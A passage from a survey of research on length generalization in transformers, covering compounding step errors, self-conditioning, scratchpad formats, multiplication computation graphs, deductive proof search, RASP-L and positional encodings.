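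The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Parity violates the assumption about luck because it has only two states, so a second error undoes the first. That makes c equal to ε and the ceiling 50%. A model that errs on 1% of steps would give the right answer to 57% of 100-step parity problems but get every step right in only 37%. Final-answer scores therefore overstate how well a model carries out the procedure. This can happen on harder tasks too. When Dziri and colleagues tested four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the correct answers followed at least one error in the working. They suspect that the model had memorized the answers, in which case the written steps did not produce them.

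Self-correction would help much more. If a model had a one-in-ten chance at every step of noticing and fixing an error, with ε still at 0.01, the ceiling would rise to 91%, however long the problem. However, *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents that picked one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, even when they kept several candidate plans, while agents that looked ahead recovered wherever the first mistake fell. An agent in those planning tasks may be able to reach the goal by another route, but a model doing a column sum would have to go back and find the wrong digit.

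It is also doubtful that errors at different steps are independent. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the reliability of a long text depends on a few decisive tokens rather than on every token equally. If the number of decisive tokens grows slowly or stops growing as the text gets longer, so does the risk of failure. This is plausible for prose, where many words could change without harm, but nearly every digit in an addition scratchpad is decisive.

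They also say that a model's errors on the decisive tokens differ from one attempt to the next, so a majority vote among several attempts removes many of them. If errors were independent, a majority vote among three attempts at each step would raise step accuracy from 99% to 99.97%, and success over 100 steps from 37% to 97%. But *LEAD* (2026) reports that on long algorithmic puzzles, a model that is consistently wrong at even one step almost never succeeds, with or without voting.

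The most important assumption is that ε stays fixed and above zero. The proofs don't depend on how a transformer works, and Dziri and colleagues note that the theorems apply to anything that performs the steps well but imperfectly, which would include a careful clerk. The theorems are therefore not evidence that models match patterns instead of following rules. They show that, under these conditions, the performer must eventually fail as problems get longer, but whether that happens at 20 steps or 20,000 depends on the size of ε, which has to be measured experimentally.

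### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which almost the only difficulty is avoiding slips. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "grape" stands for 12 and "chair" for −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 to −18. The experimenters supply both the facts and the plan, so the model doesn't have to work out what to do next.

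Seven models from the openly available Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady error rate of 1% per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer, although the task needs no more knowledge at turn 15 than at turn 1.

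Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Mistakes inherited from earlier turns don't count against a model on this measure, but accuracy still fell as the turns went by. So the models' error rate rose during the task, contrary to the assumption behind p<sup>n</sup>.

The growing length of the text and the mistakes in it were both possible causes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then tested the model at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. This effect shrank as models grew and had almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But the more errors the record contained, the worse the models did, including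 the largest ones. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will treat a record full of mistakes as a sign that another mistake is likely.

Researchers had suspected for years that errors build up in generated text because a language model trains on text written by people but has to continue from its own output when it writes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the extra errors this mismatch causes.

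Self-conditioning, in which a model copies its own earlier mistakes, is another way that a model that has learned the rule can get worse as it goes along. It does not explain the fine-tuned parity models well, because they went wrong in the first few steps of a long string, when there were few or no earlier mistakes to copy.

### What reasoning training changed

Sinha and colleagues then tested "thinking" versions of the Qwen3 models, which write out long reasoning before each answer and are trained partly by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful results. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Prompting ordinary models for a chain of thought did not have this effect.

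The reward training may have weakened the models' tendency to continue text in the same vein. Or the models may have improved because the conversation format removes their reasoning from previous turns, so they approach each new turn afresh. A test on an ordinary model, Gemma3 12B, gives some support to the second explanation. The model kept going much longer when the researchers deleted all but the most recent turns. Deleting old turns works for a running total, which needs only the latest total and the next word, but it would fail on a task that needs information from earlier turns.

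Other repairs did little. Telling the models to check their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the available context and partly because they contained mistakes of their own. Majority voting at each turn helped only slightly. Voting should remove most mistakes if they are independent and the model is usually right, so the model probably favoured a wrong answer consistently in many cases.

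Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, none of the ordinary models, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could reliably handle more than six words at once. For thinking models, the researchers searched for the largest number of words at which the total was right at least 80% of the time. The last column below converts that number into an error rate using the compounding formula.

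| Model | Additions at 80% accuracy | Equivalent steady error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These rates are only equivalents, because a thinking model may make more errors than this and correct some before it answers. A list of numbers can be added in any order, so a model could in principle do much of the work in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which are thought to require more sequential work. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they again managed much longer chains with it.

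Models from 2026 still get worse over long tasks, at least when the steps are hard. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to cause the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra's score on one of the tasks was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell less when it worked through Codex CLI, a coding tool. These stages are much harder than adding two numbers, and they may get harder as the scene grows, so the decline can't be attributed to compounding errors alone.

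*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) comes closer to the simple case. It measures the chance of failure at each of many trivial steps, in Qwen3 models of the same sizes that Sinha and colleagues used, and tests what happens when blocks of extra text interrupt the work. The interruptions caused far more errors in a counter that the model wrote and read back at every step than in the processing within each step. As with Codex's long sums, the models were better at the operation than at carrying information from one step to the next.

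If long contexts cause the failures, one remedy is to keep them short. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes that a model periodically replace its working with a summary, before its accuracy starts to fall, and continue from there. Zhou, Nova and colleagues had earlier done much the same by hand with problems that Codex left unfinished. The method depends on the summary being correct, because the model can no longer check it against the earlier steps.

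## Deeper compositions and sub-computations seen in training

In a running total or a series of coin flips, each step needs only the previous result and one new piece of input. Long multiplication is harder to organize because the solver has to work out several rows and keep them all until adding them up at the end. Dziri and colleagues chose tasks like this to test whether models can combine steps they know into solutions they have not seen.

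### A graph for 7 × 49

To multiply 49 by 7, the school method multiplies 9 by 7, writes down the 3 of 63 and carries the 6. It then multiplies 4 by 7, adds the carry and puts the result in front of the 3. As a computation graph, the solution has nine nodes:

| Layer | Node | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4 and 9 | Input digits |
| 1 | 63 | 7 × 9 |
| 1 | 28 | 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 | Last digit of 63 |
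| 2 | 6 | Carry from 63 |
| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 343 | 34 followed by 3 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input digit, so this graph has a depth of 4. Width is roughly the number of values a solver has to keep track of at once. Dziri and colleagues also use a simpler measure, average parallelism, which is the number of nodes divided by the depth. For 7 × 49 it is 9/4, or about 2.3.

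Each extra digit in the upper number (49) makes the chain of carries two layers longer. Each extra digit in the lower number (7) adds a whole new row, which doesn't depend on the other rows. Counting nodes as in the table above, with the final addition of the rows as a single operation, gives these figures:

| Digits | One-digit products | Nodes | Depth | Average parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
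| 2 by 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 3 by 2 | 6 | 26 | 7 | 3.7 |
| 4 by 4 | 16 | 65 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 5 by 5 | 25 | 101 | 11 | 9.2 |

So the graph widens much faster than it deepens. But the final addition is a large operation to count as one node, because multiplying two five-digit numbers requires adding five rows across nine or ten columns, with carries between columns.

### Three tasks inside and outside the training range

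The first of three tasks was multiplying numbers with up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle about people in a row of houses, in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who owns which car or plays which sport. The puzzle's size is measured by its number of houses and attributes.

In the third task, the model gets a list of whole numbers from −5 to 5 and has to choose the ones with the largest sum, without choosing two neighbours. For 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 the best choice is the 3 and the 5, which make 8. The standard method is dynamic programming, which solves overlapping smaller problems and stores their answers. If a<sub>i</sub> is the i-th number and d<sub>i</sub> is the best sum available from that position onwards, then

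d<sub>i</sub> = max(d<sub>i+1</sub>, a<sub>i</sub> + d<sub>i+2</sub>, 0).

The first option skips a<sub>i</sub>, and the second takes a<sub>i</sub> and so skips its neighbour. Working backwards through the example gives 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, and a second pass from the front finds the numbers that produced the 8.

With no examples or extra training, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Giving the models solved examples without steps helped little. Examples with scratchpads raised GPT-4's scores for most problem sizes, but not for the largest.

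Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on each task. They trained some models to answer directly, using about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 lists and 41,000 puzzles, and others to write scratchpads. Both kinds were nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes they had trained on but failed on larger ones. For multiplication, the scratchpad models trained on problems of up to three digits by two and failed on problems with deeper or wider graphs.

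Longer training did not improve accuracy on larger problems. The researchers continued training well past the point where accuracy had levelled off, spending $50,000 on direct answers and $40,000 on scratchpads. They were looking for grokking, in which some networks start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data. To test whether the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens was to blame, they also trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million multiplications with one token per digit. It still got three-by-three-digit problems wrong, although its training included larger ones. The model had not learned to multiply directly at all, so this result does not show how problem length affects accuracy.

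The list task has a weakness as a test of length, because the training lists varied little in length. The researchers drew them from all lists of up to five numbers, and about 91% of those have exactly five, since each added number multiplies the count of possible lists by 11. When GPT-3 answered directly, it often wrote too few outputs, much as the models of Zhao and colleagues wrote strings of the one length they had seen in training.

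### Partly correct products

The models often got some digits of a product right when the whole answer was wrong. Dziri and colleagues predicted which digits these would be by measuring how much a few input digits reveal about each output digit. For input digits X and an output digit Y, the measure is

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. A value of 1 means that X settles Y completely.

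The last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product, so the value for that digit is 1. The first digits of the factors give a value of 0.79 for the first digit of the product. For the second-to-last digit of the product, no pair of input digits gives a value above about 0.1. As predicted, the models got the first and last digits of a product right much more often than the whole product. The researchers take this as a sign that the models map a few input digits directly to an output digit.

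The first digit is good evidence for this, because long multiplication determines it last. Long multiplication also finds the last digit by multiplying the last digits of the two numbers, so that digit is poor evidence. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) treats a correct last digit as a sign that a model understands the rule. In that paper's tests of Qwen2.5 models, the small models did better on multiplications that occur often in text. The larger models were more often off by an exact multiple of ten, up to 100, as people are when they make mistakes in long multiplication, and their accuracy dropped more when a problem required a carry. This suggests that larger models rely less on memory and more on calculation, although the evidence comes only from the models' answers.

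### Matching familiar pieces

Dziri and colleagues propose that models solve such problems by "linearized subgraph matching". A scratchpad is a linearized graph, meaning one written out as text with each node after the nodes it depends on. They hypothesize that the model matches stretches of this text to similar pieces of training solutions and continues them in the same way, without having learned the rules that connect the nodes.

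To test this, they looked at each node together with everything that went into it, which they call the node's full computation. For the 34 in 7 × 49, this includes the digits 7, 4 and 9, the products 63 and 28, and the carry of 6. The same computation occurs in 7 × 149 and 7 × 249, so a model could have seen it in training without having seen 7 × 49. They counted how often these computations occurred in the training data, grouped them by depth, and compared the test problems that the models got right with those they got wrong. In multiplication and the list task, the computations behind correct answers occurred significantly more often in the training data.

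The count may be flawed. The formal definition takes the pieces from the graph the model wrote, and the training solutions contain no miscalculations, so a node whose computation includes a miscalculation could never match anything in training. Wrong answers usually contain miscalculations, so their pieces would look unfamiliar even if the model followed the rules apart from random slips. Elsewhere the paper describes the pieces as those needed to solve the problem, and counting those would avoid the flaw.

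Like the frequency results of Razeghi and colleagues, even a sound count would be evidence only that the model does not apply its rules equally well to all numbers. It would not show why. The model might have learned a general rule and become more reliable on the cases it practised most, as people do with their times tables. Difficulty also varies among numbers of the same length. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) finds that the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits strongly predicts accuracy. A better test of the hypothesis would be to train two copies of a model, leaving certain sub-computations out of one copy's training data, and compare their answers to the same problems.

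Matches at the first layer are expected, because long multiplication is supposed to use memorized one-digit products. It would be more telling if a model needed to have seen large pieces in training before it could use them. But at large depths, the frequencies of matches approach zero for right and wrong answers alike, because the researchers kept the test problems out of the training data. The fine-tuned models solved nearly all the new problems of familiar sizes, so they must have been able to join known pieces in at least some new ways, though they could not do so in larger structures.

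### Where a faulty solution goes wrong

Dziri and colleagues also sorted the nodes of each written solution into four classes. Suppose a model multiplies 49 by 7 and writes 53 for 7 × 9:

| Model writes | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 4 = 28 | Fully correct | The result and everything before it are right. |
| 7 × 9 = 53 | Local error | The inputs are right but the calculation is wrong. |
| Carry 5 | Propagation error | This is the right carry for 53, but 53 is wrong. |
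| 28 + 5 = 34 | Restoration error | The value is right, although 28 + 5 is 33. |

If the model then puts the 34 in front of the 3 from 53, it gets the correct answer, 343. The many correct products with faulty working described in the previous section must include mistakes that cancel out or are undone in a similar way.

In solutions by GPT-4 prompted with examples and by fine-tuned GPT-3, almost all nodes in the first layers were fully correct, but the share of correct nodes fell sharply towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers conclude that the models can carry out single steps, perhaps from memory, but fail to "plan and compose" them.

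But propagation errors would outnumber local ones for almost any solver that makes mistakes. In a chain of 20 steps, one slip at the fifth step produces one local error and 15 propagation errors. A propagation error also means that the model did the right calculation with the wrong number it had just written, which is some evidence that it uses its written steps.

Restoration errors are better evidence that a model is getting its results from somewhere other than its written steps. They were common in the puzzles and the list task, and Dziri and colleagues attribute them to memorization. Luck could also explain some of them in the list task, where many nodes have only two possible values, like the states in parity.

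### Adding up the rows

The scratchpad in these experiments lists every one-digit product and carry within a row, then adds all the rows in a single line. One of the error theorems assumes that this addition always succeeds, but two later examples suggest that it is one of the harder steps.

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79 and gets both partial products right, 558 and 4,340, but adds them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a six-layer model with about 10.6 million parameters learned to split a problem such as 983 × 43 into products of round numbers. It computed the small products correctly and added two numbers almost perfectly. But the format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step, and it solved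 no multi-digit multiplications. The paper attributes this to the model having too few layers to add that many numbers at once. Having the model write a subtotal after each addition would test that explanation and would probably help.

A missing step of this kind can look like a failure to compose, because the answer is wrong even though every small calculation is right. It could explain part of the failure on wide graphs, which have more rows to add.

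### Long multiplication by newer models

Newer models can write much longer solutions and choose their own steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested several of these models on multiplication with different amounts of written reasoning. It counted an answer as correct if the first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
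|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% |

Dziri and colleagues argued that building an answer one token at a time is a fundamental obstacle that telling a model to work step by step cannot remove. GPT-5 also builds its answers one token at a time, yet extra reasoning takes it from about one correct answer in seven to nearly all. The obstacle is therefore less fundamental than it looked in 2023, at least for numbers of this size. But the other models gain much less, so being able to write more is not enough by itself.

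Accuracy in multiplication still falls as the numbers grow. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50% up to eight-digit numbers, smaller ones collapsed at four digits, and all of them failed at 15. The same models could add large numbers. The paper attributes this difference to the amount of work, which grows in proportion to the number of digits in addition but with the square of that number in multiplication. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers requires 64 one-digit products, and multiplying two 15-digit numbers requires 225. If a model solved half the eight-digit problems and had the same small risk of error on every product, it would solve about 9% of the 15-digit ones. The number of steps alone could therefore explain much of the drop.

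### Chains of assignments without written steps

In arithmetic, the procedure always determines what to do next. In a deduction, the solver may have to find the next step among many statements. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, tested the simplest case, a single chain of assignments in shuffled order, such as

c = −b; a = +1; b = −a.

Here a is 1, b is −1 and c is 1. The models wrote no steps and had to give the values of all the variables in one pass. Every problem had 12 variables, but in the length tests the models learned from the answers for only the first six in the chain. The text was therefore equally long in training and testing, and only the depth changed.

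BERT, a standard transformer, did only somewhat better than chance on the seventh variable and failed after that. ALBERT, which uses the same layer repeatedly, was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and had some success with the ninth. Reusing a layer suits this task because a network that has learned to follow one link can apply the same weights to the next. ALBERT got further when the researchers varied the number of layers during training.

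BERT also did much better after ordinary pretraining on text. Zhang and colleagues traced this to two attention patterns, one that connects identical tokens wherever they occur and one that connects neighbouring tokens. When they used random data to train a new BERT to attend in these two ways, it gained most of the same advantage. Pretraining apparently helped by teaching the model how to find relevant tokens, which is where many of the scratchpad models went wrong.

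Models without pretraining also found a shortcut when they learned from all 12 answers. They solved the last variable before most of the others, perhaps by using the parity shortcut of counting minus signs, since the last variable is always 1 when there is an even number of them. When the researchers trained models on the first five variables and the last one, which encouraged the shortcut, the models did much worse on the variables in between.

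### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, let models write out their deductions and checked every sentence. Their questions use invented words so that a model cannot rely on facts from its training. For example, suppose Max is a wumpus, every wumpus is a tumpus, every tumpus is shy, and every tumpus is a brimpus. Is Max shy? The solver first concludes that Max is a tumpus. It can then conclude that he is shy, which answers the question, or that he is a brimpus, which is equally valid but does not help answer the question.

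Their program translated each written sentence into formal logic, then checked whether it followed from earlier sentences, whether it skipped a step, and whether it belonged to the proof. They call a step misleading if it starts from the right statements but its conclusion is not part of the proof.

They tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on proofs of one, three and five steps, with 400 questions in each condition. The eight worked examples in each prompt had the same number of steps as the question, so the experiment tested depth, not generalization to proofs longer than the examples. Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance.

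On the five-step questions with invented words, 93.2% of that model's steps were strictly valid under the rule used in the examples, 2.4% were valid under a different rule, and 5.9% were invalid. (The published figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) The model had never seen these facts, so it could not have memorized the conclusions. It must have learned something general about how to apply a statement about every wumpus to a particular wumpus.

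The model did well on one- and three-step proofs, but fell to chance on five-step proofs when the statements came in the reverse of the order the proof needed. At an error rate of 5.9% per step, about 74% of five-step proofs would contain no invalid step. That rate covers both the forward and reversed orders and may have been higher in the reversed one, but invalid steps alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

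Most of the failed proofs first went wrong at a misleading step, where the model had several valid next steps and chose one that didn't help prove the conclusion. It usually failed to return to the correct proof, and the longer it stayed off course, the less likely it was to return. In smaller models, the first error was more often an invalid or skipped step. The pattern remained when Saparov and He took a vote among several solutions, and when they used examples that showed a search backing out of dead ends.

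With true statements about real animals, the model did much better, and its accuracy did not fall as proofs went from three steps to five. Familiarity helped here too, because the model could use facts from its training to skip steps.

A proof with more than one valid next step needs a search procedure, but the ordinary worked examples showed only the finished path. Failing at such a proof differs from losing one's place in a long sum. Column addition has only one valid next step at each point, so its scratchpad does not have to show how to choose.

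### Broad tasks and deep tasks

Writing out an entire search may do more harm than good if the search runs into many dead ends. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) studied when this happens. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if … then". Each came with a proof search in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. The model had to classify each statement as true or false.

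Depth here is the number of distinct stages in the proof search, including dead ends, and breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. The title compares broad, shallow tasks to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a long one. The researchers fine-tuned models on problems up to the median proof length and tested them on longer ones. Some models wrote the proof search before their verdict and others gave only the verdict. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters for the pigeonhole statements and 32 billion for the rest:

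| Type of statement | Shape | Verdict only | Proof first | Proofs with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any connectives | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "if … then" | Broad, shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Whether an item is in a list | Narrow | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole statements | Narrow, deepest | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families showed the same reversal. To test whether proofs help simply by giving a model more to learn from, the researchers took models already trained on proofs and trained them further, either to write proofs or to answer directly. Writing the proof was still better on the broad tasks and worse on the narrow ones.

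To judge a pigeonhole statement, the model has to work out, in effect, whether some pigeons with a limited choice of holes must share one. The proofs can become exponentially long. Almost half the time, the model reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a verdict. When it did give one, it was right about 72% of the time, so unfinished proofs caused most of the gap.

The high score for direct answers on these statements is weaker evidence of deduction than it seems. Tong and colleagues made the data set's roughly 51,000 statements from only 36 conditions by placing the brackets in every possible way. If the same condition appears with short proofs in training and longer ones in the test, a model could recognize it and recall the verdict from training without deducing anything.

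The largest gain from written proofs, about forty points, also came partly from a difference between the training and test data that was unrelated to length. In training, 99% of the "if … then" statements were true, but in the test only 14% were. The model that answered directly still answered "true" too often and identified only 27% of the false statements. When true and false statements count equally, it scores 59% and the model that wrote proofs scores 67% to 70%, which reduces the gain to about ten points.

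Correct verdicts did not always come from correct proofs. The researchers used Lean to check a 7-billion-parameter model's work on 100 longer problems of each type. When the verdict was right, the written search was also right in 90.5% of cases for lists and 83.7% for statements with any connectives, but only 62.5% for pigeonhole statements and 39% for "if … then" statements. Saparov and He, however, had found that correct answers were a fairly good guide to correct proofs if skipped steps were allowed.

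In a simpler experiment with a similar trade-off, Tong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on B separate chains of D symbols each. The model had to say whether two symbols belonged to the same chain, and the test pairs were further apart than any in training. When the model answered directly, its accuracy on those pairs fell roughly as 1/B², but when it first listed the symbols in the second symbol's chain, accuracy stayed high however many chains there were.

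Depth had the opposite effect. The longest chains that a network could learn grew in proportion to its width (the number of values it holds for each token) when it answered directly, but only in proportion to the square root of its width when it wrote the list. Doubling the length of the chains therefore took twice the width for direct answers and four times the width for written lists. The one symbol that matters becomes hard to pick out in a long list. The researchers do not claim that this explains the unfinished pigeonhole proofs. Their large models also learned from fixed proofs, so the results may not carry over to models that learn through reinforcement which steps to write and when to stop.

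## Which procedures transformers can learn for every length

Researchers distinguish three reasons a model may fail on longer problems. The first is expressivity: there may be no weights that let a transformer carry out the procedure. The second is learnability: suitable weights may exist, but training may not find them. The third is length generalization: training may find weights that work at the training lengths but fail beyond them.

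Expressivity is the least serious limit on models that write out their steps. Theorists have proved that a transformer can carry out any computation a computer can, if it writes enough steps. But as Kraus and colleagues point out, these proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that a model could learn them from a finite number of examples.

### Walking around a loop

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a task on which the three questions have different answers. The model gets a shuffled list of arrows between points, such as a>x, n>y, q>a, t>n, y>t, x>q, and must output whether the arrows lead from a to t. The arrows always form either one large loop or two loops of half the size. Here a leads to x, then q, then back to a, so the answer is no.

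A transformer with enough layers or enough written steps can express the solution. But when Abbe and colleagues trained transformers to answer directly, the number of examples they needed rose roughly exponentially with loop size. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task in 100,000 training steps once the smaller loops had seven points.

The researchers explain this by the task's "globality", the smallest number of input tokens a model must combine to do better than guessing if it already knows how often each token occurs. When the two small loops have n points each, any n − 1 arrows look the same whether there is one loop or two, so a model that combines only a few arrows does no better than guessing and has no partial success to build on. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn only tasks whose globality stays constant as the input grows.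 They prove, under some technical assumptions, that a variant of the loop task is too hard to learn efficiently.

The models learned the task easily when the training examples included the written walk, as in a>x>q>a, because each step requires only the arrow that leaves the current point. Under similar assumptions, Abbe and colleagues prove that room to write steps doesn't help a model that is never shown what to write.

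But the walk the model learned did not work on longer loops. In one experiment, every problem had 24 points, and the walks took 6 steps in training and 12 in testing. The model soon became perfect on the training walks but failed on the longer ones, even though the test inputs were no longer than the training inputs.

### Programs that a transformer can run

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose a way to predict which tasks a transformer trained on short problems will also solve at longer lengths. They start from RASP, a programming language whose instructions mirror the operations of a transformer. One kind of instruction changes the value at each position separately. Another works like attention and averages, for each position, the values at earlier positions that meet some condition. A program can't contain loops, because a transformer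 has a fixed number of layers.

Transformers can represent some RASP programs that are hard for them to learn. The researchers therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L (L for "learnable"). RASP-L programs use only small whole numbers. They can check which of two positions comes first, or move one position forwards or back, but they can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

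Their simplest example is counting. Given the prompt "2 5 >", the model has to write 2 3 4 5 and stop. This procedure chooses each token:

1. Find the most recent start marker and read the two numbers after it, a and b.
2. Look at the last token written. If it is ">", write a. If it is b, write the end marker.
3. Otherwise, write the number that comes after the last token.

The counting procedure is the same for any length, and it translates into a short RASP-L program. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. The starting and finishing numbers could fall anywhere from 0 to 155, so the models had practised every individual step and only the length was new. When every training sequence had the same length, the models did not generalize at all, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' later finding with four-letter strings.

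Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to longer problems if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, the solution must have a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training examples. They suggest that this is because transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data.

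A task that doesn't involve length illustrates this. A transformer had to say whether all 20 bits in a string were ones. In training, the last five bits always were, so it could have learned to ignore them. But it got every test string right when the only zero was among those five. In RASP-L, checking for a zero anywhere takes one line, and ignoring the last five bits would make the program longer.

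### Ten symbols beyond training

To test the conjecture, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch and compared them on inputs 10 symbols longer than any in training. The tasks with short programs extended well and the others did not. The lengths and results they report include these:

| Task | Format | Longest in training | Result on longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Numbers in order | 50 | Nearly perfect at 100 |
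| Copying | Every symbol different | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Copying | Only two symbols | Various | Failed |
| Addition | Ordinary | Various | No better than chance at 5 or more tokens beyond training |
| Parity | No written steps | Various | No better than chance at 5 or more tokens beyond training |
| Addition | Reversed, with labels | Just over 40 | Most runs perfect at 50 |
| Parity | Labels and scratchpad | 40 | All runs perfect at 50 |

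Zhou, Bradley and colleagues explain the failure on two-symbol strings much as Qian and colleagues explained the failure on repeated digits. In both accounts, matching no longer finds a unique place when symbols repeat, so the model has to work out its exact position.

Ordinary addition also requires arithmetic on positions, to find the two digits for each column, and the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry from the far end. The new format deals with both problems. It turns 54 + 37 = 91 into

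`a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7 > b 1 a 9`.

The letters, called index hints, label the columns, so the model can find the right digits by matching letters. The answer starts with the units digit, so each carry depends only on the column just finished. The 50-digit test sums in the table were the hardest kind, in which a carry runs through every column, as in 381 + 619.

Index hints alone were enough for models to solve longer sums with random digits, where long chains of carries are rare. But with the answer in the usual order, models failed on sums whose carry chains were longer than any in training. When the researchers changed the training data so that short and long carry chains were equally common, models generalized even with the answer in the usual order, as the condition about varied data predicts. RASP-L can express addition in that order too, but the program is much longer.

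### When a scratchpad makes the task harder

RASP-L also explains more exactly why written steps help. No RASP-L program can compute parity in a single pass, because RASP-L has no loops. With a scratchpad, the loop runs outside the model, which makes one update in each pass.

The parity scratchpad in this experiment lists only the labels of the ones, with the running parity between them. For the input `a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0`, the model writes `+ c - d +`, where plus means even and minus means odd. To continue, it finds the next label followed by a one and flips the sign. Some models trained on up to 30 bits, and all models trained on up to 40, were perfect at 50 bits. Anil and colleagues' parity scratchpad had no labels, and their fine-tuned models failed on longer strings. These results make it more likely that the format was the main cause of those failures.

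Other scratchpads make the required program longer. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues show this with the task of finding the most common symbol in a string. Transformers that answered directly did very well, and some trained only on strings of up to 10 symbols still got about half of 60-symbol strings right. Models trained to write out steps that would seem natural to a person, but are harder to express in RASP-L, learned more slowly and gave fewer right answers on longer strings. The steps included sorting, but a version without sorting had a similar effect.

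A plausible reason is that attention can compare the symbols' frequencies in a single pass, while the written version requires a series of intermediate results that must all be right. So steps that help a person may add work for a transformer.

The strongest evidence for the conjecture is that the researchers used it to design new formats for addition and parity, and the formats worked. It has weaknesses as a theory. Finding the shortest RASP-L program is probably infeasible in general, so the researchers count a task as hard when they can't write a short program for it, though someone else might find one. They also say they can't predict how far a model will generalize, and they don't claim that the trained networks contain anything like the programs.

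### Telling a transformer where each token is

The position encoding can make the same training data lead to different results on longer problems. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained models with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, addition, parity and SCAN. For the tasks they generated themselves, the training problems had lengths of up to 20 and the tests went up to 40. They compared four encodings with no encoding at all:

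| Encoding | How it represents position | Results on longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Adds a pattern for "token 1", "token 2" and so on | Poor |
| Rotary | Rotates internal values by an angle that depends on position | Poor |
| ALiBi | Weakens attention steadily with distance | Middling |
| T5's relative encoding | Learns an adjustment for each distance, with one shared value for all long distances | Best of the four |
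| None | Gives no position information | As good as T5's or better |

Models with no position encoding can still work out where tokens are, which makes their success less surprising. In this kind of transformer, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If it attends to all of them equally, the start marker gets half of the attention at position 2 and a hundredth at position 100, so the model can infer the position from that share. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a model without an encoding can recover positions in its first layer and distances in later ones. After training, its attention patterns were most like those of a model with T5's encoding.

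In their study of shortcuts, Liu and colleagues found that removing the encoding improved accuracy on longer inputs but did not make it perfect.

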